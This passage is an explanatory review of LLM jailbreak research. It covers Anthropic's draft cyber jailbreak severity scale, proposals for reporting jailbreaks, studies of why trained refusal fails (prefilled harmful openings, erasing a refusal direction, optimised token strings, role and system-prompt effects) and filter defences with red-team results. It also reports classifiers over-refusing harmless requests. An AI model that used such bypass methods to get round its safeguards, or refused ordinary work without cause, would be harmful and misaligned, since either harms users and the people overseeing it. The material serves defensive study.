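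The exploit is harder to excuse. Anthropic makes an exception for finding flaws that other models could also find, but it wants to block exploit development even when other models could produce the same exploit. The one demonstration therefore looks like a real but small failure, though less so if the researchers did most of the exploit development by hand. Anthropic published its categories later, so they might also differ from what the classifiers were set to block in June.

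### The draft severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cybersecurity and scores a technique on four axes:

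| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds specialists up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
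| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might take great prompting skill to set up but give expert-level attack code to a novice. Another might work for anyone but produce a long list of supposed flaws, most of them not real, which would lower its score for capability gain.

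Writing G, B, W and D for the scores on the four axes, the total is

T = G + B + W + D, provided that G > 0.

If G is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational), however easy it is to find or use. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples of this level, a benign case of SQL injection (a way of attacking databases) that appears in common tutorials. Above CJS-0, the rating rises with the total score from CJS-1 (low) through CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

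Each level represents a jailbreak several times as serious as the level below. If the factor were three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one. This helps make sense of adding the scores. Suppose that the risk is the product of four factors, g, b, w and d, one for each axis. Then

log(g × b × w × d) = log g + log b + log w + log d,

so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. It also makes sense to stop when there is no capability gain, because a product with a zero in it is zero. But the sum is only as good as the assumption that a point means the same on every axis. Losing two points of capability gain and gaining two of discoverability leaves the total unchanged, and Anthropic hasn't shown that these changes affect the risk equally.

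The total score sets a minimum severity level, which Anthropic can raise if the scores seem to understate the danger. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes the risk much worse. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

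### Scoring Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is large. Breadth scores zero if the technique finds only this flaw, and more if it finds many kinds. Ease of weaponization depends on how much work remains before the attacker has a working attack, and discoverability depends on who knows the technique. A narrow technique known to one discreet researcher could therefore get a modest total, even though its output would expose servers worldwide. The power to raise the level matters in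 such cases, and Anthropic specifically mentions new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely deployed software, even when the technique that found them is narrow or unreliable.

Jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell today gives an attacker no new capability, because scanners already detect it. The jailbreak is so rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing it would have done before scanners could detect the vulnerability.

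By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding rates CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new. But if the capability gain were even one point, all the other scores would count, and by mid-June newspapers had described the technique. The scale would have given the two sides common terms, but it couldn't have settled their dispute, because the rating depends heavily on whether the finding gave attackers new capability, which is what they disagreed about.

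### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic's CJS scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS rates the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still has the 10 it received in 2021, even though every scanner can now find it. CJS rates how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, so its scores have to change as other tools improve. This suits jailbreaks better, but someone has to keep re-testing the alternatives, and old ratings can mislead.

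A CVSS severity score is also not enough to decide which flaws to fix. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites research which found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. Security teams therefore use other measures as well. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The SSVC framework helps organisations decide how urgently to act, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA now uses it in place of its CVSS-based repair rules.

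The CJS scale partly accounts for this, since a public technique that works on the first try is more likely to be used. But these are guesses about future misuse, and a developer can also search its logs for actual misuse. A separate estimate based on those logs, similar to EPSS, would be useful.

The scale also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Each company would have to adjust the score for its own deployment, and the newsletter predicts that most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

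The newsletter Resilient Cyber mainly objects that companies that maintain the scale for judging their own models will have trouble persuading anyone that they apply it fairly. Its author would prefer that an outside body take over the work, and suggests AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that OWASP is developing. The author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in its adoption, but the problem is real, because a company that advertises how well its models withstand attack has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. In a separate bounty programme for jailbreaks of its classifiers, Anthropic decides awards at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric.

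Outside graders would have difficulties too. They would need to know what the model can do without its safeguards to measure capability gain properly, and they would need the logs to estimate real misuse, but the developer controls both. Some outsiders avoid the problem by rating only the text. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, for example, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and includes automated checks for particular technical content in the answers. This is easier to repeat, but an answer could pass such a check without telling an attacker anything new.

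### Reporting a jailbreak

Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue in AI Frontiers that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

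OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. But participants must sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may not be allowed to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, since a record of a known danger could help a future plaintiff.

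Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, reasoning that chemical and biological jailbreaks are hardly less dangerous than cyber ones.

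They want developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements to the full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected companies;
- publish the rubric for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year round and for many kinds of harm;
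- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with one another.

For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse independent of the developers. It would collect reports, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo long enough for a fix, the finder could publish and would receive a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. The idea comes from software security, where the CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process.

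The embargo assumes that developers can fix jailbreaks reasonably quickly. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, which supports their view that fixes can be fast, but it also blocked harmless coding more often. A clearinghouse that published only the time to fix would reward developers for blocking too much, so it should probably also publish over-refusal figures.

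### A government process

CNAS is more concerned with how the government responds when it hears about a jailbreak. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new reports. They would reproduce the attack and variations on it, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, inform the rest of the government and decide when it was safe to publish.

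Three of CNAS's four measures of severity resemble Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the content is compared with what people can already get, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. CNAS adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out. According to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours but needed days to extend it to agents working over many turns. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, though a jailbreak that covers long tasks would probably score higher on breadth.

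The government would then match its response to the rating. CNAS's options range from having the developer fix the specific jailbreak to cutting off public access, with wider changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users in between. The government could also help protect the systems attackers would likely target. In June, about a day after Jassy's call, the government issued an order that ended public access.

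Under CNAS's process, officials themselves would have run the comparison with weaker models and could have tried the technique on harder flaws, which would have been better than relying on Anthropic's tests. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and the NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable 5 was public. Both agencies might find it awkward to conclude that a jailbreak was minor after their own side had treated it as an emergency. An independent clearinghouse would have less of a stake in the answer, but neither proposal would oblige the government to wait for its conclusion.

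## Why trained refusal gives way

Developers can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, as Anthropic did within three weeks of hearing about one from Amazon, but attackers keep finding new ones. Researchers have looked for underlying causes in what safety training rewards, which part of a reply it changes, and how refusal works inside the network. These explanations overlap, and different jailbreaks may have different causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as still insufficiently understood.

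### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is still the best-known account of why trained refusal gives way. It argues that safety training fails in two ways, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse prohibited requests, and these objectives can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt that sets refusal against the first two. Suppose a publisher trains a chatbot not to reveal the endings of its detective novels, and a reader asks for the murderer's surname as a six-letter crossword answer. An apology doesn't fit in six letters, so the required format favours giving the name. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model has to answer with a single letter.

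Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. If the chatbot had learned Icelandic in pretraining but the publisher's examples of refusal were all in English, a reader who asked in Icelandic might get the murderer's name, because the chatbot would understand the question without having learned to refuse it in that language.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, two leading models in spring 2023, using 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests. When the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful opening, it complied with seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the required opening was just "Hello!". When they instead ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, it complied with eight (25%), but with none when they reversed those rules. These comparisons suggest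 that the conflict between instructions and refusal mattered, although the numbers are small and the required opening had no effect on Claude.

Claude resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It even refused a harmless request in a role-play setting. But at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests. Mismatched generalization predicts this result, since the training helped only against the attacks it covered.

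This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any failure after the fact. Whenever a model complies, one can say that its training didn't cover the request. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data for either model, so they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a more testable version. It predicts that attacks a model resists separately can succeed in combination, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. The 2023 results give this some support. Three simple attacks succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests against Claude, and a prompt that combined them succeeded on 66%. If the three attacks succeeded independently of each other, trying them separately would have worked on less than half of the requests.

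### The first few words of a reply

An attack that dictates the opening of a reply may work because safety training mostly changes how replies begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They studied two small models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. The safety-trained version of Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests.

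The researchers then made the base models, which had only been pretrained, begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is the most natural continuation of such an apology. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

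To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. Let T be the trained model, B the base model, x the request, and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ the part of the harmful answer before position t. The divergence at that position is

Dₜ = sum over tokens v of P_T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × log[P_T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P_B(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability, and grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the base model gives each a 50% chance. The divergence is about 0.64 if training changes these chances to 99% and 1%, but only 0.005 if it changes them to 55% and 45%.

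For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the base model and the assistant was much higher at the first few tokens than later. This suggests that safety training mainly changed the first few tokens, but it doesn't prove it. Later words in any text depend heavily on earlier ones, so the two models might agree more there even after thorough safety training. The divergence also includes every other change that turned the base model into an assistant.

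A more direct test gave the trained Llama the beginning of a harmful answer and checked whether it continued. It did so 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

Training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut because the model gets little practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through. People who write example replies don't normally start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer grades the model's own replies, and few of those start harmfully once the model has learned to open with an apology.

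As a remedy, Qi and colleagues gave the trained Llama further training on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. They tested it with three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
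| Adding an optimised string of tokens, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adding an optimised string of tokens, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the randomness settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying the randomness settings, third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model remained almost as useful on ordinary requests. The first two tests closely resemble the new training examples, so the model should do well on them, and the optimised strings are better evidence. Their success rate fell by half or more, so shallow training was probably part of the problem. But they still worked on nearly one request in five, so either the new training was still too shallow or these attacks also exploit something else.

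Later work suggests that training can affect more of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a different training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations contain a clear signal that a reply is harmful, which gets clearer as the reply goes on. The researchers could detect this signal much more easily when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn than in the activations at the reply's own words. It seems that the activations contain the information needed to stop the reply, but the model doesn't use it.

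### How refusal works inside the network

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations. At each token and layer, these form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

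r = (mean activation for harmful instructions) − (mean activation for harmless instructions).

They calculated this for many layers and positions and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. They then tested it in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the activations' component along this direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

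These experiments changed the activations and observed the result, so they show that the direction helps cause refusal. Erasing it barely changed scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics. Refusal therefore seems largely separate from the abilities it is supposed to restrict, which matters a great deal for models that anyone can download and edit.

The refusal direction may also explain how some jailbreak prompts work. Arditi and colleagues added an optimised string to 128 harmful requests to one small model. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This test used only one string and one model, so the mechanism it suggests may not generalise.

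One direction doesn't account for all refusals. With that direction erased and no system prompt, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests in a standard test. Adding its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, reduced this to 4.4%, even though the direction was still erased.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions in a model's activations can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were similar to one another, and less similar to those for refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful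 requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core, while components specific to each category shape the style of the refusal.

*Minionese* also summarises a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. This might help distinguish Wei and colleagues' two explanations. The representation of harmfulness should remain if a prompt works by making objectives compete, but it should be weak or missing if the model never learned to treat that kind of input as harmful.

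The findings suggest that these models have few independent mechanisms to stop them from complying when an input suppresses the main refusal signal, though Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for the largest commercial models. The findings are weaker evidence that refusal is a thin layer on top of the model, because researchers have found simple directions for sentiment and truth too, and recognising that a request is harmful may take a lot of computation even if the result ends up in one direction.

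### Harmful replies that remain likely

If safety training only makes certain openings less likely, a model that refuses may still have a substantial chance of answering. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured that chance for single prompts. For a prompt x and replies of L tokens, they define harmful reachability as

H(x) = sum of P(y | x) over all replies y that a judge considers harmful.

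There are far too many possible replies to add up, so the researchers looked only eight tokens ahead and followed at most the two most probable tokens at each step. This left up to 256 continuations, which a small language model judged.

In one test, four open-weight models refused all 100 harmful requests when the software always picked the most probable token. But the average harmful reachability was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who repeated the requests to Mistral with random sampling would therefore soon get some responses with harmful openings.

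Eight tokens are too few to contain instructions for anything dangerous, so the judge was mostly deciding whether the reply had begun to comply. To test whether this predicted harmful full replies, Kapoor and colleagues collected 100 full replies to each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template, and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the target model.

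The results also show that a model can firmly refuse plain requests and still give in to attacks. Both Qwen models had seemed about as safe as Llama when the requests were undisguised. But when the researchers used the most effective of 18 templates for each request, reachability rose to about 0.91 for both Qwen models, compared with 0.78 for Mistral and only 0.14 for Llama. Shallow training alone doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers had already checked less likely responses to the plain requests, beyond the most likely refusal, and found little compliance among them.

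### The same attack with a different system prompt

Developers usually test a jailbreak with a default system prompt or none, but businesses give models many different roles. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack the same and changed only the system prompt. They tested three attacks on seven open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, using five system prompts that each gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of these prompts made any model comply with an undisguised harmful request.

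In the most extreme case, one attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% when the model had a conscientious personality. Of the other two attacks on that model, the same personality raised one's success rate by four points and left the other's unchanged. Personality could also protect a model. One of the five personality prompts lowered an attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from its default of 54% to 2%.

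Park and colleagues report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality had a higher success rate than the default. This count is weak evidence of a general weakening, because if the default were just another prompt, the highest of five equally good alternatives would still beat it about five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of 21 combinations. The size of the changes is much better evidence that the system prompt matters. The attackers had also developed their attacks against the default, which should have made it the easiest setting to attack.

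Practical roles also had large effects. Making Llama 2 13B a philosophy tutor raised the success rate from the default 14% to 64%, while making it a software performance engineer lowered it to 4%. The meaning of the role, not just its wording, probably explains some of this, since rewriting the five personality prompts didn't change the order of their success rates.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the activations just before the reply, whether an attack would succeed. Each system prompt's average position along the resulting axis had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate. For role prompts the classifier hadn't seen, the correlation fell to 0.61. They call the axis refusal-related, but they fitted it to jailbreak outcomes and did not show that moving the activations along it would change those outcomes.

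Safety training may teach refusal mainly in the settings it uses. This mismatched generalization is a plausible explanation for why refusal can become weaker or stronger in a setting the developer never intended to affect safety. A single published success rate may therefore describe a configuration that few of the developer's customers use.

### Whether more capable models refuse more robustly

A more capable model should be better at recognizing a disguised request, but also at following an obscure or complicated one. Wei and colleagues observed both effects. A well-known role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the weaker model usually couldn't decode them.

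They argued that making models larger would solve neither of their two problems. More capabilities mean more kinds of input for safety training to cover. And competing objectives are part of the training method. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, its objective included a reward for replies people preferred and a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = average reward − β × (divergence from the base model),

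where the divergence is the KL divergence again and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI also included a term for predicting ordinary text. A larger model has the same trade-off. This shows that some tension will remain, but not how much, since a developer can give refusal more weight and accept more over-refusal.

Comparisons within model families support the view that size alone does little. Arditi and colleagues list these success rates for models of different sizes:

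| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks written by people | Jailbreaks refined by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% |

A tenfold increase in model size made no consistent difference to vulnerability, and the larger Qwen models were more vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks. Model family mattered far more than size. Newer models aren't necessarily safer either. In Park and colleagues' default setting, one attack succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 88% against the newer Llama 3 8B. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how vulnerable frontier models are.

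However, more capable models were slightly more robust in the competition that AISI ran with Grey Swan AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also refused far more cyber jailbreaks than its predecessor, but new releases usually come with new safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to capability. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough that nobody could talk them into harmful answers. By the time of the talk, AISI's team had still jailbroken every model it had tried, developing more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved.

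Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, found that across 79 models, replies to harmless questions predicted jailbreak success about as well as replies to a typical category of harmful ones. Robustness may therefore depend more on a model's general style of responding, which the developer's training shapes, than on specific knowledge of each danger. But capable models may also share a style, so this result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of capability.

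Reasoning models may resist jailbreaks better because they can work out what a request is for before they answer, and more reasoning generally makes a given model harder to jailbreak. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' comparisons, however, an automated attack succeeded more often against a reasoning model. It worked in 57.0% of runs against Llama 3.1 8B and 64.2% against a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With 120 runs per model, that gap could easily be chance. A second version of the attack produced a wider gap, with success rates of 58.3% against Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% against the reasoning version.

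Even the wider gap may have little to do with reasoning, because any further training can weaken refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the harmless task of summarising conversations, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although Gemma's rate hardly changed. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model with the same safety training, only one of which had been trained to reason.

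## Training defences and filters around the model

Trained refusal is weak partly because the same model that refuses a request could also fulfil it, so a single well-chosen prompt can change the outcome. Developers have tried to strengthen the training and have also put separate filters around the model. The filters have generally resisted attacks better, but they block some harmless requests and use computing power, and attackers have still bypassed the best of them.

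### Stronger training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with refusals as the correct replies, and repeats the process on the improved model. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

average over requests g of [max over a in A of L(θ, a(g))],

where a(g) is request g as attack a disguises it, and L is a loss that is high when the model complies. The maximum is the hard part. An attacker can type anything, so the developer can train only on the attacks it has thought of or found. Other attacks may still work, as optimised strings sometimes did after Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2. The developer also has to mix in harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse anything that looks odd.

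Other methods train the activations directly. The best known, circuit breakers, dates from 2024. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a second copy on both harmful and ordinary text. If h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ the trained copy's, the loss is roughly

a × max(0, cos(h′, h)) on harmful text + b × |h′ − h|² on ordinary text,

where cos is 1 if the activations point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and a and b set the balance between the two goals. The model's processing of harmful text comes apart, while its processing of ordinary text stays much the same. A model trained like this tends to produce nonsense when it starts on a harmful answer, whichever prompt led there. The developer doesn't have to foresee the prompt, but does need examples of the harmful content. Circuit breakers stopped most of the automated attacks their designers tried. Later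 in 2024, Nathaniel Li and others found that people working over several messages got past this and similar defences far more often.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through its written policy before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It gives a model the policy text along with a request and collects chains of thought that apply the policy. It keeps the examples that a judge model rates highly and trains on them with the policy text removed, so the model learns to recall the policy unaided. Reinforcement learning then rewards replies that a judge model with access to the policy rates as correct. The reasoning takes extra time and tokens, even on harmless requests. OpenAI reported that the method made its models harder to jailbreak and less prone to over-refusal. That is plausible, since reasoning can help separate a dangerous request from one that only sounds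 dangerous. But the attacker's text is part of what the model reasons about, so a misleading prompt can also cause errors in the reasoning.

As Xu and colleagues point out, training adds very little to the computation needed for each answer once it is finished. But the developer has to repeat it for every new model, which takes computing power, expertise and good data, whereas many filters can be reused with other models.

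Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared the two approaches at Anthropic. They replayed a random tenth of the prompts from a large jailbreak test against several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a filter on the input brought this down to 2%, and a further filter on the output to 0.5%. Xu and colleagues measure a defence by the relative fall it causes in the attack success rate:

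defence success rate = (rate without the defence − rate with it) / rate without it.

By this measure, safety training achieved 12.5% and the two filters together about 96%. Even the untrained model's rate was low, probably because the testers had often reworded their questions until the answers were no longer harmful. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused in over 90% of the company's cyber jailbreak tests without its classifiers. But filters still outperform safety training. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, reports that a jailbreak of the main model's refusals is much easier to develop than an attack on the classifiers.

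### How Anthropic builds a Constitutional Classifier

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals and permits explanations of household products and high-school chemistry. The list includes permitted topics to limit over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry might learn to flag chemistry in general.

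Sharma and colleagues then had a "helpful-only" model, one with no training in refusal, write requests in every category and replies to them. They translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known kinds of jailbreak. They also prompted a model with descriptions of such techniques to write new attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. Because the examples come from the written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the rules, generating fresh examples and retraining.

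The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt and labels it harmful or harmless. It also learns to block prompts that set up a code, because the output classifier doesn't see the prompt and so couldn't decode the reply.

The output classifier has to work while the user is watching the answer appear. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens, training minimises

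−[sum over t of y × log pₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − pₜ)],

plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text. This penalises confident mistakes most. The system stops the reply as soon as pₜ passes a threshold, so the highest estimate anywhere in the reply decides whether the user gets all of it. A long harmless answer gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers. For the version meant for deployment, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the filters could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from a public collection of real chats.

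### What the 2025 test showed

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It described the system to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language model judged it at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's answer. Participants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had counted, which a real attacker couldn't do. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and a survey to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

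None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six at the half-detail standard, but none had fully detailed answers to more than five. Many of the higher-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some relied on rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, and others contained answers so long that they matched the grader's list by volume alone. One report appeared to succeed completely only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired.

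The best participant got full answers to six of the ten questions across all their attempts. Sharma and colleagues used this 60% rate to illustrate how the filter might hinder a long project. If an attacker needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This calculation probably overstates the filter's protection. An attacker may already know how to do some of the steps, and the questions varied widely in difficulty, from four successful reports on the hardest to more than 30 on the easiest.

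A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. One would expect a filter that blocks nearly half of everything to stop a lot of attacks as well. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a practical version with more rules for permitted content and a smaller, cheaper classifier model, and limited it to chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts made with techniques that they had kept out of its training data:

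| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With the practical classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | Over 95% |
| Extra refusals on real conversations | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The 0.38-point increase represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A version of the improved classifiers covering all four kinds of weapon had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. More importantly, the human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the practical version with the low refusal rate. The practical version was tested only against ready-made prompts, which couldn't adapt to it.

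Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers, and AISI counts one fully successful human attack on them in more than 3,700 hours. That is still a strong result for a filter, and much stronger than anyone has shown for refusal training alone.

### The cheaper version of January 2026

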